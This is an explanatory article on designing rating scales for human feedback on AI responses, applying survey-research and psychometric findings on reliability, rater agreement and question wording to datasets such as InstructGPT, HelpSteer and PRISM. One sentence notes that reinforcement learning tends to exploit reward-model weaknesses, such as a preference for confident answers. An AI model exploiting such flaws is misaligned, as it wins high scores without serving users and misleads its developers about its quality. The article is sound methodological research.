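# Rating scales for human feedback on AI outputs: lessons from survey research and psychometrics

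## What a rating measures and how its quality is judged

A rating scale is a question with an ordered set of answers, for example five points that run from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Psychologists and survey researchers have studied such scales for about a century, mostly to measure opinions, abilities and symptoms. Developers of language models now depend on them too. They pay raters to read and judge what a model has written, and use the judgments to train and compare models. The wording of the question, the number of points and the labels on the points all affect the answers, so task designers need a way to tell a good scale from a bad one. Most of the tools for this come from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

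### How a judgment reaches the model

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant how to get a deposit back, and the assistant writes two responses. A rater can score each one on its own, say 4 out of 5 (an absolute rating), or pick the better one (a comparative judgment).

Training mostly uses comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Good written answers are expensive, though, and qualities such as tone are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, whereas most people can compare two responses fairly easily. So raters compare pairs, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, which is a model that assigns a score $r$ to any response. The standard formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

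$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether either answer to the tenant was any good.

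In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher reward scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise it tends to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Rating errors matter so much because they affect what the language model learns. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, the reward model will score such answers highly and the language model will learn to produce them.

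Evaluation uses the same kinds of judgment without the training step. Developers either average the absolute ratings of each system's responses, or fit the comparison formula to whole systems and rank them by the resulting scores, as public "arena" leaderboards do.

Rating AI outputs is only partly like answering a survey. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that raters judge many similar items in a row, usually judge something other than themselves, and work for people who want to predict judgments on new items rather than estimate what a population thinks. But "which of these responses is most helpful?" is still an opinion question, and people often form opinions on the spot, influenced by the question and its context.

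### Four steps from question to answer

The standard account of how people answer such questions comes from *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). A person interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and then fits the judgment to one of the available options. The rating of the tenant's answer can go wrong at any step.

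Raters can understand the same question differently. Asked "How helpful is this response?", one rater thinks about whether the tenant will get the money, and another about whether the response is thorough and polite. When a question's meaning is unclear, people use the context to interpret it. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favored the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% favored it. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% did, apparently because people took it for an anti-inflation measure. Scattering the same inflation questions through the questionnaire produced no such rise (8.8%), and in a replication with a different obscure issue, the effect disappeared once the wording explained the issue. Similarly, raters who have just answered twenty items about dangerous requests may well interpret an undefined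 "helpful" in light of those items.

Next the rater has to recall relevant facts and experiences, such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit, which deductions are lawful, and what happened the last time she moved out. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare this to drawing a sample that overrepresents the most accessible beliefs. A rater who has just lost a deposit will recall different things from one who has never rented. People who know or care little about a topic may recall almost nothing and judge by surface cues, which for the tenant's answer would probably be its length, formatting and confident tone. Recall also varies from day to day, so a person whose views haven't changed can give the same answer two different scores.

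To form a judgment, the rater weighs what she has recalled. If a response is clear and kind but gives the wrong deadline, she has to decide how much the error matters. She also needs a standard of comparison, and a mediocre answer looks better after a string of terrible ones. Eckman and colleagues cite a study by Beck and others in which tweets that came later in the sequence were less likely to be flagged as hate speech or offensive language, though the study's design could not show whether contrast with earlier tweets, fatigue or something else was responsible.

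Finally, the rater has to turn a judgment such as "decent, with one bad error" into a number. One rater gives it a 3, another gives it a 4, and a third never gives a 5 to anything. Some raters also adjust the score to stay consistent with their earlier scores or to avoid seeming harsh.

This account describes raters who make an effort. Many satisfice, giving an answer that is just good enough, and some tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence). In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) acknowledges that the four-step model neglects such motivational and social sources of error and needs to be supplemented with other theories.

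### True score and two kinds of error

Psychometricians summarize what can go wrong in one line:

*observed score = true score + systematic error + random error*

The true score is the value the rating would have without error. Systematic error shifts ratings in the same direction each time, while random error would cancel out over many repetitions. Suppose the tenant's answer deserves a 3. A lenient rater adds about a point to everything, which is systematic error, but today she skims past a useful paragraph and takes a point off, which is random error. The recorded score is 3, but only because the two errors cancelled.

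Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things rated. Validity is the degree to which the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. High reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes. For example, raters who unknowingly score answers by length will agree almost perfectly, so their scores will be highly reliable but close to worthless as a measure of helpfulness.

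Conversely, a scale can have no systematic error but a great deal of random error. Such a scale measures the right quality, and the average of many ratings is accurate, but any single score is a poor guide. The correlation between a score and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.50 limits the correlation to about 0.71.

### Measuring agreement between raters

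The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability when several raters score the same items. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For ratings of responses:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{responses}}{\sigma^2_{responses} + \sigma^2_{raters} + \sigma^2_{error}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{raters}$ is the variance from differences in leniency between raters. If real differences between responses contribute a variance of 1.0, leniency 0.2 and everything else 0.8, the "absolute agreement" ICC is 1.0/2.0 = 0.50. The "consistency" ICC leaves out the leniency term and is 1.0/1.8, or about 0.56. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, since the gap is evidence of systematic differences between raters. Consistency is enough when every rater scores every response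 and only the ranking matters. Most rating projects split the responses among many raters, so one response may score higher than another just because it drew a lenient rater. Absolute agreement is the relevant figure for these projects.

The ICC also depends on which responses the study includes. If the same raters, with the same leniency and error, rated only responses from one competent model, so that the real variance fell from 1.0 to 0.25, the ICC would drop to 0.20. Comparing ICCs across datasets is therefore risky.

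An ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores any constant gap between raters. If one rater always scores one point above another, their correlation is 1. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) gives an example in which two language models scored 3,666 work tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.76, but one model scored 8.6 points higher on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts such gaps as disagreement, was 0.65. Removing the average gap raised it to 0.71.

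Krippendorff's alpha, like several related measures, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The simplest of these measures is Cohen's kappa, which applies to two raters and unordered categories. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two raters each call 90% of responses "helpful", they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only 0.33. Alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled among items. It works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

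Agreement between raters can depend more on what they are asked than on who they are. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), four raters coded a set of research papers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper had used, which is printed in the paper, but 0.54 on whether the paper had used it properly. "How helpful is this response?" is much closer to the second question because it also requires judgment.

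Using expert raters does not necessarily make ratings on harder questions reliable. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute calibration session and with written descriptors for the points. The overall ICC for a single rater was 0.27. The least reliable scale, on boundaries and disclaimers, had an ICC of 0.09 and an alpha of −0.20. A steady gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. If one rater always gives a 4 and another always a 2, they disagree on every response, while scores shuffled between them would match about half the time. The boundaries scores show a similar gap, with one psychiatrist giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses and another spreading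 scores over 3, 4 and 5.

Interviews showed that the two psychiatrists applied different standards. The strict one gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues take this as a real difference in values rather than measurement error. The disagreement is also a failure at the first of the four steps, since the scale did not specify which standard to apply. A more specific question would probably have brought the scores closer together, but it would have required choosing one psychiatrist's standard in advance.

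There is no agreed threshold for a good ICC. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's cut-offs, under which 0.70 is "good". *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's guideline, under which 0.70 is only "moderate". Liljequist and colleagues say the threshold should depend on the intended use, which seems right.

### What averaging fixes

If random error is independent between raters, averaging $k$ of them divides its variance by $k$. The Spearman-Brown formula turns this into a prediction, where $R$ is the reliability of one rater:

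$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With a single-rater reliability of 0.50 and three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives (3 × 0.50)/(1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75. For the psychiatrists' data, it predicts 0.525 for the average of three raters from a single-rater ICC of 0.269, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report.

| Raters averaged | One rater at 0.50 | One rater at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
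| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The gains from adding raters shrink quickly, and buying nine ratings for every response is often impractical. This is less of a problem for evaluation than for training, because evaluation can average over many responses as well as over raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collected human ratings of 300 responses, and agreement on individual responses was only modest. When averaged for each of the 25 models, though, the ratings correlated at about 0.51 with those from a panel of language models acting as judges. Noise alone could not produce that correlation, but a taste shared by people and model judges could.

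Averaging doesn't remove errors that all raters share. If every rater believes that a landlord has sixty days to return a deposit and the law gives thirty, averaging a thousand ratings will produce a precise but wrong score. Shared error can come from the question itself, from recruiting all the raters in the same place, or from a common preference for long, confident prose. It can also raise measured reliability. If all raters favor long answers, score differences caused by length are treated as real differences between responses in the intraclass correlation (ICC), which increases it.

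The psychiatrists' disagreement is a separate problem, because those raters differ from one another. Using more psychiatrists would give a more stable average, and statistical models that estimate each rater's severity can correct for consistent differences in how harshly they rate. But Jafari and colleagues object that the average may not represent any clinician's actual view, and adding raters would not resolve that objection.

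### How researchers compare two scales

Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, says researchers have spent a hundred years running experiments that compare ways of asking the same question. In the basic design, the split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a question and compare the answers, as in the Monetary Control Bill study. Random assignment shows that the version caused the difference, but researchers need an outside criterion to judge which version is better. Eckman and colleagues describe a study by Kern and others that used one, the performance of models trained on the labels. The study randomly assigned raters to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language on one screen or on two. Raters using two screens labeled more tweets as hate speech and more as offensive, and models trained on their labels performed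 better on several measures.

In test-retest studies, researchers ask the same people the same question twice and measure how well the answers agree, usually with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, list the interval between the two occasions among the key considerations. If it is too short, people remember their answers, and if it is too long, the thing being measured may have changed. Ratings of model outputs partly avoid the second problem because the output stays the same, though the rater may have learned more about the subject in the meantime. A retest cannot detect a stable bias, because the bias affects both ratings.

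The multitrait-multimethod experiment goes furthest in separating the kinds of error. Raters judge several qualities, such as helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, on each of several scales, such as five labeled points, seven points with only the ends labeled, and a slider. Ratings of helpfulness on different scales should correlate strongly. If helpfulness and clarity correlate more when both use the slider than when they use different scales, the excess comes from the slider. A statistical model then splits the variance of each score into a part due to the quality, a part due to the method and a random part. If these shares are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, reliability is 0.70 (the share that is not random), validity is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, and their product, 0.60, is the share of the variance due to the quality. Raters judge the same thing several times, so they may remember their earlier answers or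 tire, and the experiment cannot separate an error common to all three scales from the quality itself.

DeCastellarnau (2017) reports in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* that studies attribute between 36% and 85% of the variance in measurement error to characteristics of the question. She also found it hard to draw general conclusions from the 88 publications she used, partly because they differ in what they count as quality. Some measure reliability or validity, while others measure the number of skipped questions or a tendency to pick extreme answers, and a scale can do well on one of these and badly on another.

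## The rating questions that feedback datasets ask

Few developers publish what their raters see. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on learning from human feedback, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He also notes that hardly anyone has studied how small changes in the interface affect raters. The few teams that have published at least part of their rating question use very different designs.

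### Scoring a response

InstructGPT is a family of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge outputs. A rater saw the user's request beside one output and a scale headed "Rating (1 = worst, 7 = best)", with no words on the points in between. Below the scale were yes/no questions. The published list has eleven, including whether the output fails to follow the instruction, makes things up or gives harmful advice. A rater could give the answer to the tenant a 5 overall and still record that it gave harmful advice.

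In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023), raters score each response on five qualities (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) instead of giving one overall score. Each quality has a five-point scale with written criteria for every point. On the complexity and verbosity scales, a higher number means more of the quality, not a better response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept this form. The most recent version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), labels the helpfulness points from "not helpful" through "slightly", "partially" and "mostly" to "perfectly helpful", and requires raters to justify the score in 50 to 250 words.

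Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received up to four responses, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants, because Kirk and colleagues worried that people would anchor on their earlier numbers. They also told the models to limit responses to 50 words so that length would not affect the scores.

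These are all absolute ratings, but raters usually saw more than one response to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 raters scored two responses to each prompt, one after the other. In PRISM, the model with the highest score continued the conversation, so raters were also choosing a model when they gave scores.

### Choosing between responses

InstructGPT raters scored the outputs one by one, then ranked all the outputs for each prompt from best to worst. Each prompt in the training data had four to nine outputs, and the instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality.

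*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early dataset, which was built from live conversations. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behavior. The buttons also recorded how strong the preference was. Lambert counts eight of them, four on each side. There was no button for a tie. Workers who found the responses equally good or bad were told to press the small A or the small B in the middle, which in effect recorded a tie. Bai and colleagues left these weakest preferences out of the dataset.

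HelpSteer3-Preference has six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus "Neither response is valid". It has no tie option either. Under its guidelines, raters who see no difference should slightly prefer the shorter response. Arena, the public leaderboard where users compare anonymous models, offers a tie option.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Format | Points | Labels | Midpoint | Option to skip | Test of the task in the method section | Agreement |
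|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, score | Overall quality of one output | Absolute | 7 | Ends only | Yes, no label | Skip button | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues, ranking | 4–9 outputs for one prompt | Comparative | Ranks | "Best" and "worst" | Ties allowed | Skip button | Not reported | 72.6% among training raters, 77.3% among a separate group |
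| Bai and colleagues | Two responses in a live chat | Comparative, with strength | 8 | Letters A and B | No | Not reported | Not reported | About 63%, workers with researchers |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Five qualities of one response | Absolute | 5 | Criteria for every point | Yes | If the sample contains personal data | Not reported | Weighted kappa for helpfulness 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end |
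| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 scores | Five qualities of one response | Absolute | 5 | Words and a description for every point | Yes | Flags for unsuitable tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 preference | Two responses | Comparative, with strength | 6 | Words for every point | No | The same flags, and "Neither response is valid" | Not reported | Weighted kappa 0.890 after filtering |
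| Kirk and colleagues | One response, with up to four to score | Absolute | Slider, stored as 1–100 | Ends only | Yes, no label | N/A on follow-up questions only | Not reported | None possible, as raters share no responses |

### Who decides what "helpful" means

Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their own intuitions about what makes a response good. They hoped that varied judgments from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They did tell workers that lying isn't helpful, and gave worked examples. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes a response good, because they wanted to record how people differ.

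InstructGPT raters did get a definition, but it changed between training and evaluation. When they labeled training data, helpfulness to the user came first. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness came first for most tasks. An output could still win if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as legal advice. A friendly, clear answer that gave the tenant the wrong deadline could therefore have ranked high in the training data and low in the evaluation.

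The HelpSteer3 guidelines settle most of these trade-offs by ranking helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should normally count only as a tie-breaker. Raters are to choose "much better" when the helpfulness scores differ by at least two points, so the comparison partly repeats the two absolute ratings. It is unclear how closely raters followed the rule on length. About 31% of their written justifications contain a word related to length, such as "concise" or "detailed", but some of those words may refer to content.

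Detailed rules also exclude some requests from rating. HelpSteer3 raters had to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated, so the tenant's question would probably not have received a score.

### Why these scales, and did anyone test them?

Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why they used seven points, and Bai and colleagues don't explain their number of buttons. The reasons that papers give mostly concern the format. Ranking made it faster to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. Wang and colleagues cut the number of responses per prompt from four in HelpSteer to two in HelpSteer2 to reduce the mental load, and had the same person rate both because this gave better-calibrated scores in their early analysis. They prefer scores on several qualities to a simple choice between responses because scores carry more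 information, and a separate verbosity score helps distinguish length from quality. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they reused the six-step scale from an earlier collection.

Kirk and colleagues make the fullest case for a scale. They argue that a slider encourages subjective answers, shows how strong a preference is, and yields scores that researchers can turn into rankings, whereas rankings can't be turned into scores. They also concede that a slider takes more effort to use, adds noise, and makes scores harder to compare between people.

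None of these method sections describes testing a draft question on a few people to see how they understood it. Questions were revised during data collection instead. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, dropped a question on whether an output was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate about how someone might use it, and replaced it with narrower ones. When they surveyed their raters, all 19 who replied agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. That is weak evidence that the raters understood the instructions the same way, since two people can each be sure of a different reading.

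A small trial might have caught an inconsistency in their instructions for a separate toxicity task. Raters also had to score "continuity", how plausibly an output continues a text. The instructions introduce it as a score from 0 to 2, then define the scores 1, 4 and 7, and later use 2 as the score for a plausible output. On the 1-to-7 scale, a 2 is close to "not at all plausible". The 2 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

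### Reading the agreement figures

The agreement figures in the table are not comparable. Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. report percentages that are not corrected for chance. If ties are ignored and each response is equally likely to win, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and 63% to about 0.26.

The HelpSteer figures are weighted kappas, which penalize a four-point gap far more than a one-point gap, and they come after heavy filtering. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified edge cases with their vendor, used up to five raters per response, kept the three who agreed most, and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Dropping the samples with the widest remaining gaps raised it to 0.791. Overall, they discarded about half of the ratings. Because they made these changes together, the figures don't isolate the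 effect of the clearer instructions.

Keeping the raters who agree most also raises agreement whether or not those raters are right. If the tenant's answer gives the wrong deadline, two raters might check the deadline and score the answer 0 and 1, while three miss the error and score it 3, 4 and 4. The procedure would keep the three who missed it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, and they chose their cut-off as a compromise.

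Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428, probably because nearly all the responses were coherent (the mean was 3.64 out of 4), which left few real differences for raters to agree on. Correctness and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.94. Wang and colleagues infer that correctness largely decides helpfulness once every response is readable. Raters may also have chosen a number for one question and repeated it for the next, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

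The same scale can also produce different patterns depending on who manages the ratings. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's ratings cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while another vendor's cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors trained people differently, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier.

### How far rating resembles answering a survey

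Eckman and colleagues illustrate their argument with the InstructGPT screen, which, like a web survey, shows people something to read and a closed set of answers. They argue that rating tasks and surveys also both need answers that capture what people really think, from people who represent the relevant population. Raters have the same reasons to take shortcuts as survey respondents, who often skip instructions and don't open definitions behind a link. The InstructGPT screen puts extra information on three of its questions behind such links. Eckman and colleagues suspect that definitions would work better inside the question, but know of no study that has tested this on raters. Much of their case consists of similar hypotheses, and its clearest direct support is the experiment comparing one screen with two.

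Eckman and colleagues concede that raters, unlike survey respondents, repeat one task many times. This repetition is more likely to change the size of survey effects than to remove them. Practice and feedback can correct a misreading that a survey respondent would never discover, but fatigue and the influence of earlier items have far longer to build up. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that raters improve with experience and evidence that they get worse, so the net effect is uncertain. They do not discuss the pressure on raters when a project removes people for low agreement, which gives everyone else a reason to guess what the others will say.

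Raters judge a response on the screen rather than themselves, so they depend less on memory, and parts of their judgment can be factually wrong. Anyone can look up the deadline for returning a deposit, for example, and HelpSteer3 raters could use a search engine. So survey findings about forgetting or hiding embarrassing facts matter less here, but findings about unclear words and fitting a judgment to a scale should carry over. How well they carry over depends on the dataset. PRISM participants gave personal opinions on topics they had chosen, with no guidelines, which is close to a survey. HelpSteer3 raters applied many pages of rules and defended their scores in writing, which is closer to grading exams.

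The difference in aim is what most limits how well survey findings transfer to feedback data. A survey estimates a population figure, so any wording that pushes everyone's answers upward spoils the estimate. In training data, wording that adds half a point to every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so little is lost. Wording that adds half a point only to long answers does more damage because it can change the ranking. Most survey experiments report how far the overall percentage moved, which isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. To do that, researchers have to compare the rankings that two wordings produce, or the models trained on them. Evaluation is closer to a survey because a system's average score is itself an estimate of a population figure, and a change of wording between two evaluations can look like a change in the system.

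## Wording the question and avoiding agreement bias

Vague questions can change the ranking of responses because each rater applies her own standard. Questions that ask about two things at once can also change the ranking.

### One quality per question

Suppose the rating screen asks "How clear and accurate is this answer?", and the answer to the tenant is a pleasure to read but gives the wrong deadline. One rater splits the difference and picks the middle point. Another decides that a wrong deadline outweighs everything else and picks the lowest. The two raters agree about the answer, yet their scores differ, and the numbers don't reveal why. Survey researchers call such questions double-barreled. The repair is to ask two questions:

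- How accurate is this answer's advice about getting the deposit back?
- How easy would this answer be for the tenant to understand?

If the project also needs an overall score, the designer can ask for one separately or combine the two scores using weights chosen in advance. Even when the questions are separate, raters may not judge the two qualities separately, as the close correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 suggests.

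Some double-barreled questions are harder to spot because the second part is a reason. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, discuss a long-running US survey's statement that employers should make special efforts to hire and promote qualified women because of past discrimination. A person might reject the claim about the past, the duty of employers or the proposed remedy, and would answer "disagree" in each case. "This answer is helpful because it cites the law" has the same problem.

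Questions should use plain words. Eckman and colleagues repeat the survey guideline that a question should need no more than an eighth-grade reading level. The question about the answer to the tenant, with a definition included, might read: "How helpful is this answer? A helpful answer gives correct steps that the tenant can take to get the deposit back." Raters will still disagree about what counts as helpful, but less widely.

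Questions worded with near-synonyms can get different answers. Pasek and Krosnick, in *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, cite a study in which an average of 73% of respondents said they "favored" a set of policies, while only 45% said they "supported" them. Replacing "helpful" with "useful" halfway through a project could therefore shift the scores.

Examples in the instructions need similar care. Eckman and colleagues report that people tend to leave out uncommon cases when a survey question lists only common examples, and that raters also rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines. If every example of a bad answer contains a wrong deadline, raters may miss the problem in an answer that gives the right deadline but tells the tenant to do something unlawful.

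### Why people agree

Another way to ask is to present a statement, such as "This answer is helpful", and have raters agree or disagree. Designers like this format because one set of response options fits every statement. Its best-known weakness is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any assertion. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) counts more than a hundred studies that found it. The paper lists three explanations, each with some support: some people are agreeable and want to avoid friction, some assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to it, and some are satisficing, which favors agreement because people look for reasons to confirm a claim before they look for reasons to reject it. Paid raters have at least as much reason as survey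 respondents to defer to whoever wrote the task.

Researchers detect acquiescence by reversing the statement for a random half of the sample. Suppose 60% of raters find an answer helpful, and 15%, whatever their opinion, agree with anything they read. Then 66% will agree that the answer is helpful (the 15% plus 60% of the rest), but only 51% will disagree that it is unhelpful. Without acquiescence both figures would be 60%, and here the 15-point gap equals the share of raters who always agree. The test is imperfect because reversed statements are rarely exact opposites. A rater who finds the answer middling may reject both, which shrinks the gap.

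According to Pasek and Krosnick, some 10–20% of survey respondents agree with both a statement and its opposite. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which pooled several of its own samples, found that the size of the bias varies with the sample and the quality being measured, so a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

Agreement bias does little harm to feedback data if it only shifts all of a rater's scores upward. But the scores of a rater who agrees with everything don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The worst case is a comparison phrased as a statement, such as "Response A is better than Response B", because the bias favors the response the statement calls better. Randomizing which response comes first would turn this bias into noise, but asking "Which response is better?" avoids the bias.

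Yes/no questions are also open to acquiescence, including those in checklists like the one on InstructGPT's labeling screen. Pasek and Krosnick suggest naming both possibilities, so "Does this answer give harmful advice?" would become "Does this answer give harmful advice, or does it not?"

The traditional remedy for agreement bias is to balance the statements, so that agreement means a high score on half of them and a low score on the other half. Pasek and Krosnick object that this only moves people who always agree to the middle of the final scale, where they may not belong either. Reversed statements are also harder to answer. To say that the advice is clear, a rater has to disagree that it is "not clear", which is a double negative. "Helpful" can also be reversed as "unhelpful", "not helpful" or "useless", which differ in meaning.

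### Asking about the quality directly

An item-specific question names the quality being rated in its response options. For example, "How helpful is this answer?" has options from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Dykema and colleagues explain why this should be easier than an agree-disagree item. Suppose a rater thinks an answer is pretty helpful and sees the statement "This answer is very helpful". She has to compare "pretty" with "very", decide whether they are close enough to count as agreement, and then choose how strongly to agree. She could reasonably agree because the two are close, or disagree because "pretty" falls short. With the item-specific question, she only has to find the option nearest to "pretty helpful".

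Moderate statements are even worse, since disagreeing that an answer is "fairly helpful" can mean that it is useless or that it is excellent. "Strongly disagree" is also ambiguous because it can express an extreme opinion or great certainty about a mild one.

Saris and colleagues tested the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples of each participating country's population. People answered three questions in one format during the main interview. About an hour later, random subgroups answered them again in different formats, so the researchers could run a multitrait-multimethod analysis. The table gives the average quality (reliability times validity) across countries, and each range shows how that average varies between questions.

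| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors do (two of three questions) | 14 | 5 points: 0.74–0.76 | 5 points: 0.37–0.40 with "usually", 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 4 points: 0.80; 11 points: 0.76–0.82 | 4 points, "not at all true" to "very true": 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 4 points: 0.85–0.89 in the main interview, 0.76–0.77 when repeated | 5 points: 0.48–0.51; 7 points: 0.44–0.47 |
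| Effects of immigration | 23 | 11 points: 0.76–0.81 | 5 points: 0.44–0.47; 7 points: 0.27–0.35; 11 points: 0.21–0.32 |

Item-specific questions did better in nearly every country, regardless of which format people saw first. In the two immigration experiments, most of the difference came from validity. On one question about whom to admit, the five-point agreement statement was slightly more reliable than the item-specific question (0.92 against 0.89), but its validity was only 0.55. People seem to have had their own habits for using the agreement scale and applied them consistently, so a retest would not reveal the problem.

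The third question about doctors, on whether they keep the truth from their patients, is an exception. Its item-specific version had a quality of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the "usually" statement. Saris and colleagues suspect this is because patients can't know what doctors hide from them. If so, good wording doesn't help much when people lack the information to answer, as may happen when raters with no legal knowledge judge the tenant's deadline.

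Some of the measured gap may also come from differences in content. The item-specific question asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the statement was that it should allow *more*. Someone content with the current level could choose "some" and still disagree with the statement.

Later tests give a weaker result. Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments that compared the formats, though each experiment measured only some aspects of quality:

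| Outcome | Item-specific better | Statements better | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Same option chosen down a list | 2 | 1 | 2 |

They found that the paired questions often differed in other ways, such as the order of the options, and that no experiment had separated all these effects. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared agree-disagree statements with item-specific questions about political influence in two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study. The statements were as reliable and valid as the item-specific questions, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. At the University of Wisconsin Survey Center, researchers randomly assigned 64 people to an agree-disagree or item-specific version of a scale measuring trust in medical researchers. Dykema and colleagues report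 that the item-specific version gave people more trouble, because interviewers read 11 questions aloud and the options kept changing. Raters who can see the options on a screen would not have that problem.

The case for item-specific questions is therefore good, though weaker than the 2010 experiments alone suggest. Rating tasks also have little reason to avoid them. Surveys benefit from agree/disagree statements because dozens of topics can share one grid, and long-running surveys need consistent wording to track trends. Asensio Manjon, Revilla and Weber (2022) examined ten major surveys in *An overview of the scales' characteristics* and found that all ten still use such statements, for between 5.8% and 15.7% of their items. A rating task usually has a handful of questions, and writing a separate set of options for each takes minutes. Agreement scales are most likely to enter a rating task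 through a borrowed questionnaire.

### Qualities with one pole or two

The response options also have to match whether the quality is unipolar or bipolar. A unipolar quality, such as importance, runs from none to a maximum. A bipolar one, such as satisfaction, runs between two opposites with a neutral point between them, so raters have to judge both direction and strength.

Helpfulness can be rated on a unipolar or a bipolar scale. On a unipolar scale, an answer that ignores a tenant's question and an answer that would cost her the deposit both get "not at all helpful". A bipolar scale from "very harmful" to "very helpful" separates them, but its midpoint could mean that the answer does nothing or that its good and bad advice cancel out. Two unipolar questions, one about help and one about harm, distinguish all these cases but require an extra judgment.

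Length is bipolar, with the best value in the middle. If a scale runs from "much too short" to "much too long" and two raters choose opposite ends, their average is "about right", though neither of them thinks so. The share of raters who choose each side is therefore more informative than the average. An agreement scale is almost always bipolar, even when the quality in the statement is not. Negative numbers beside the points can also make a unipolar scale look bipolar.

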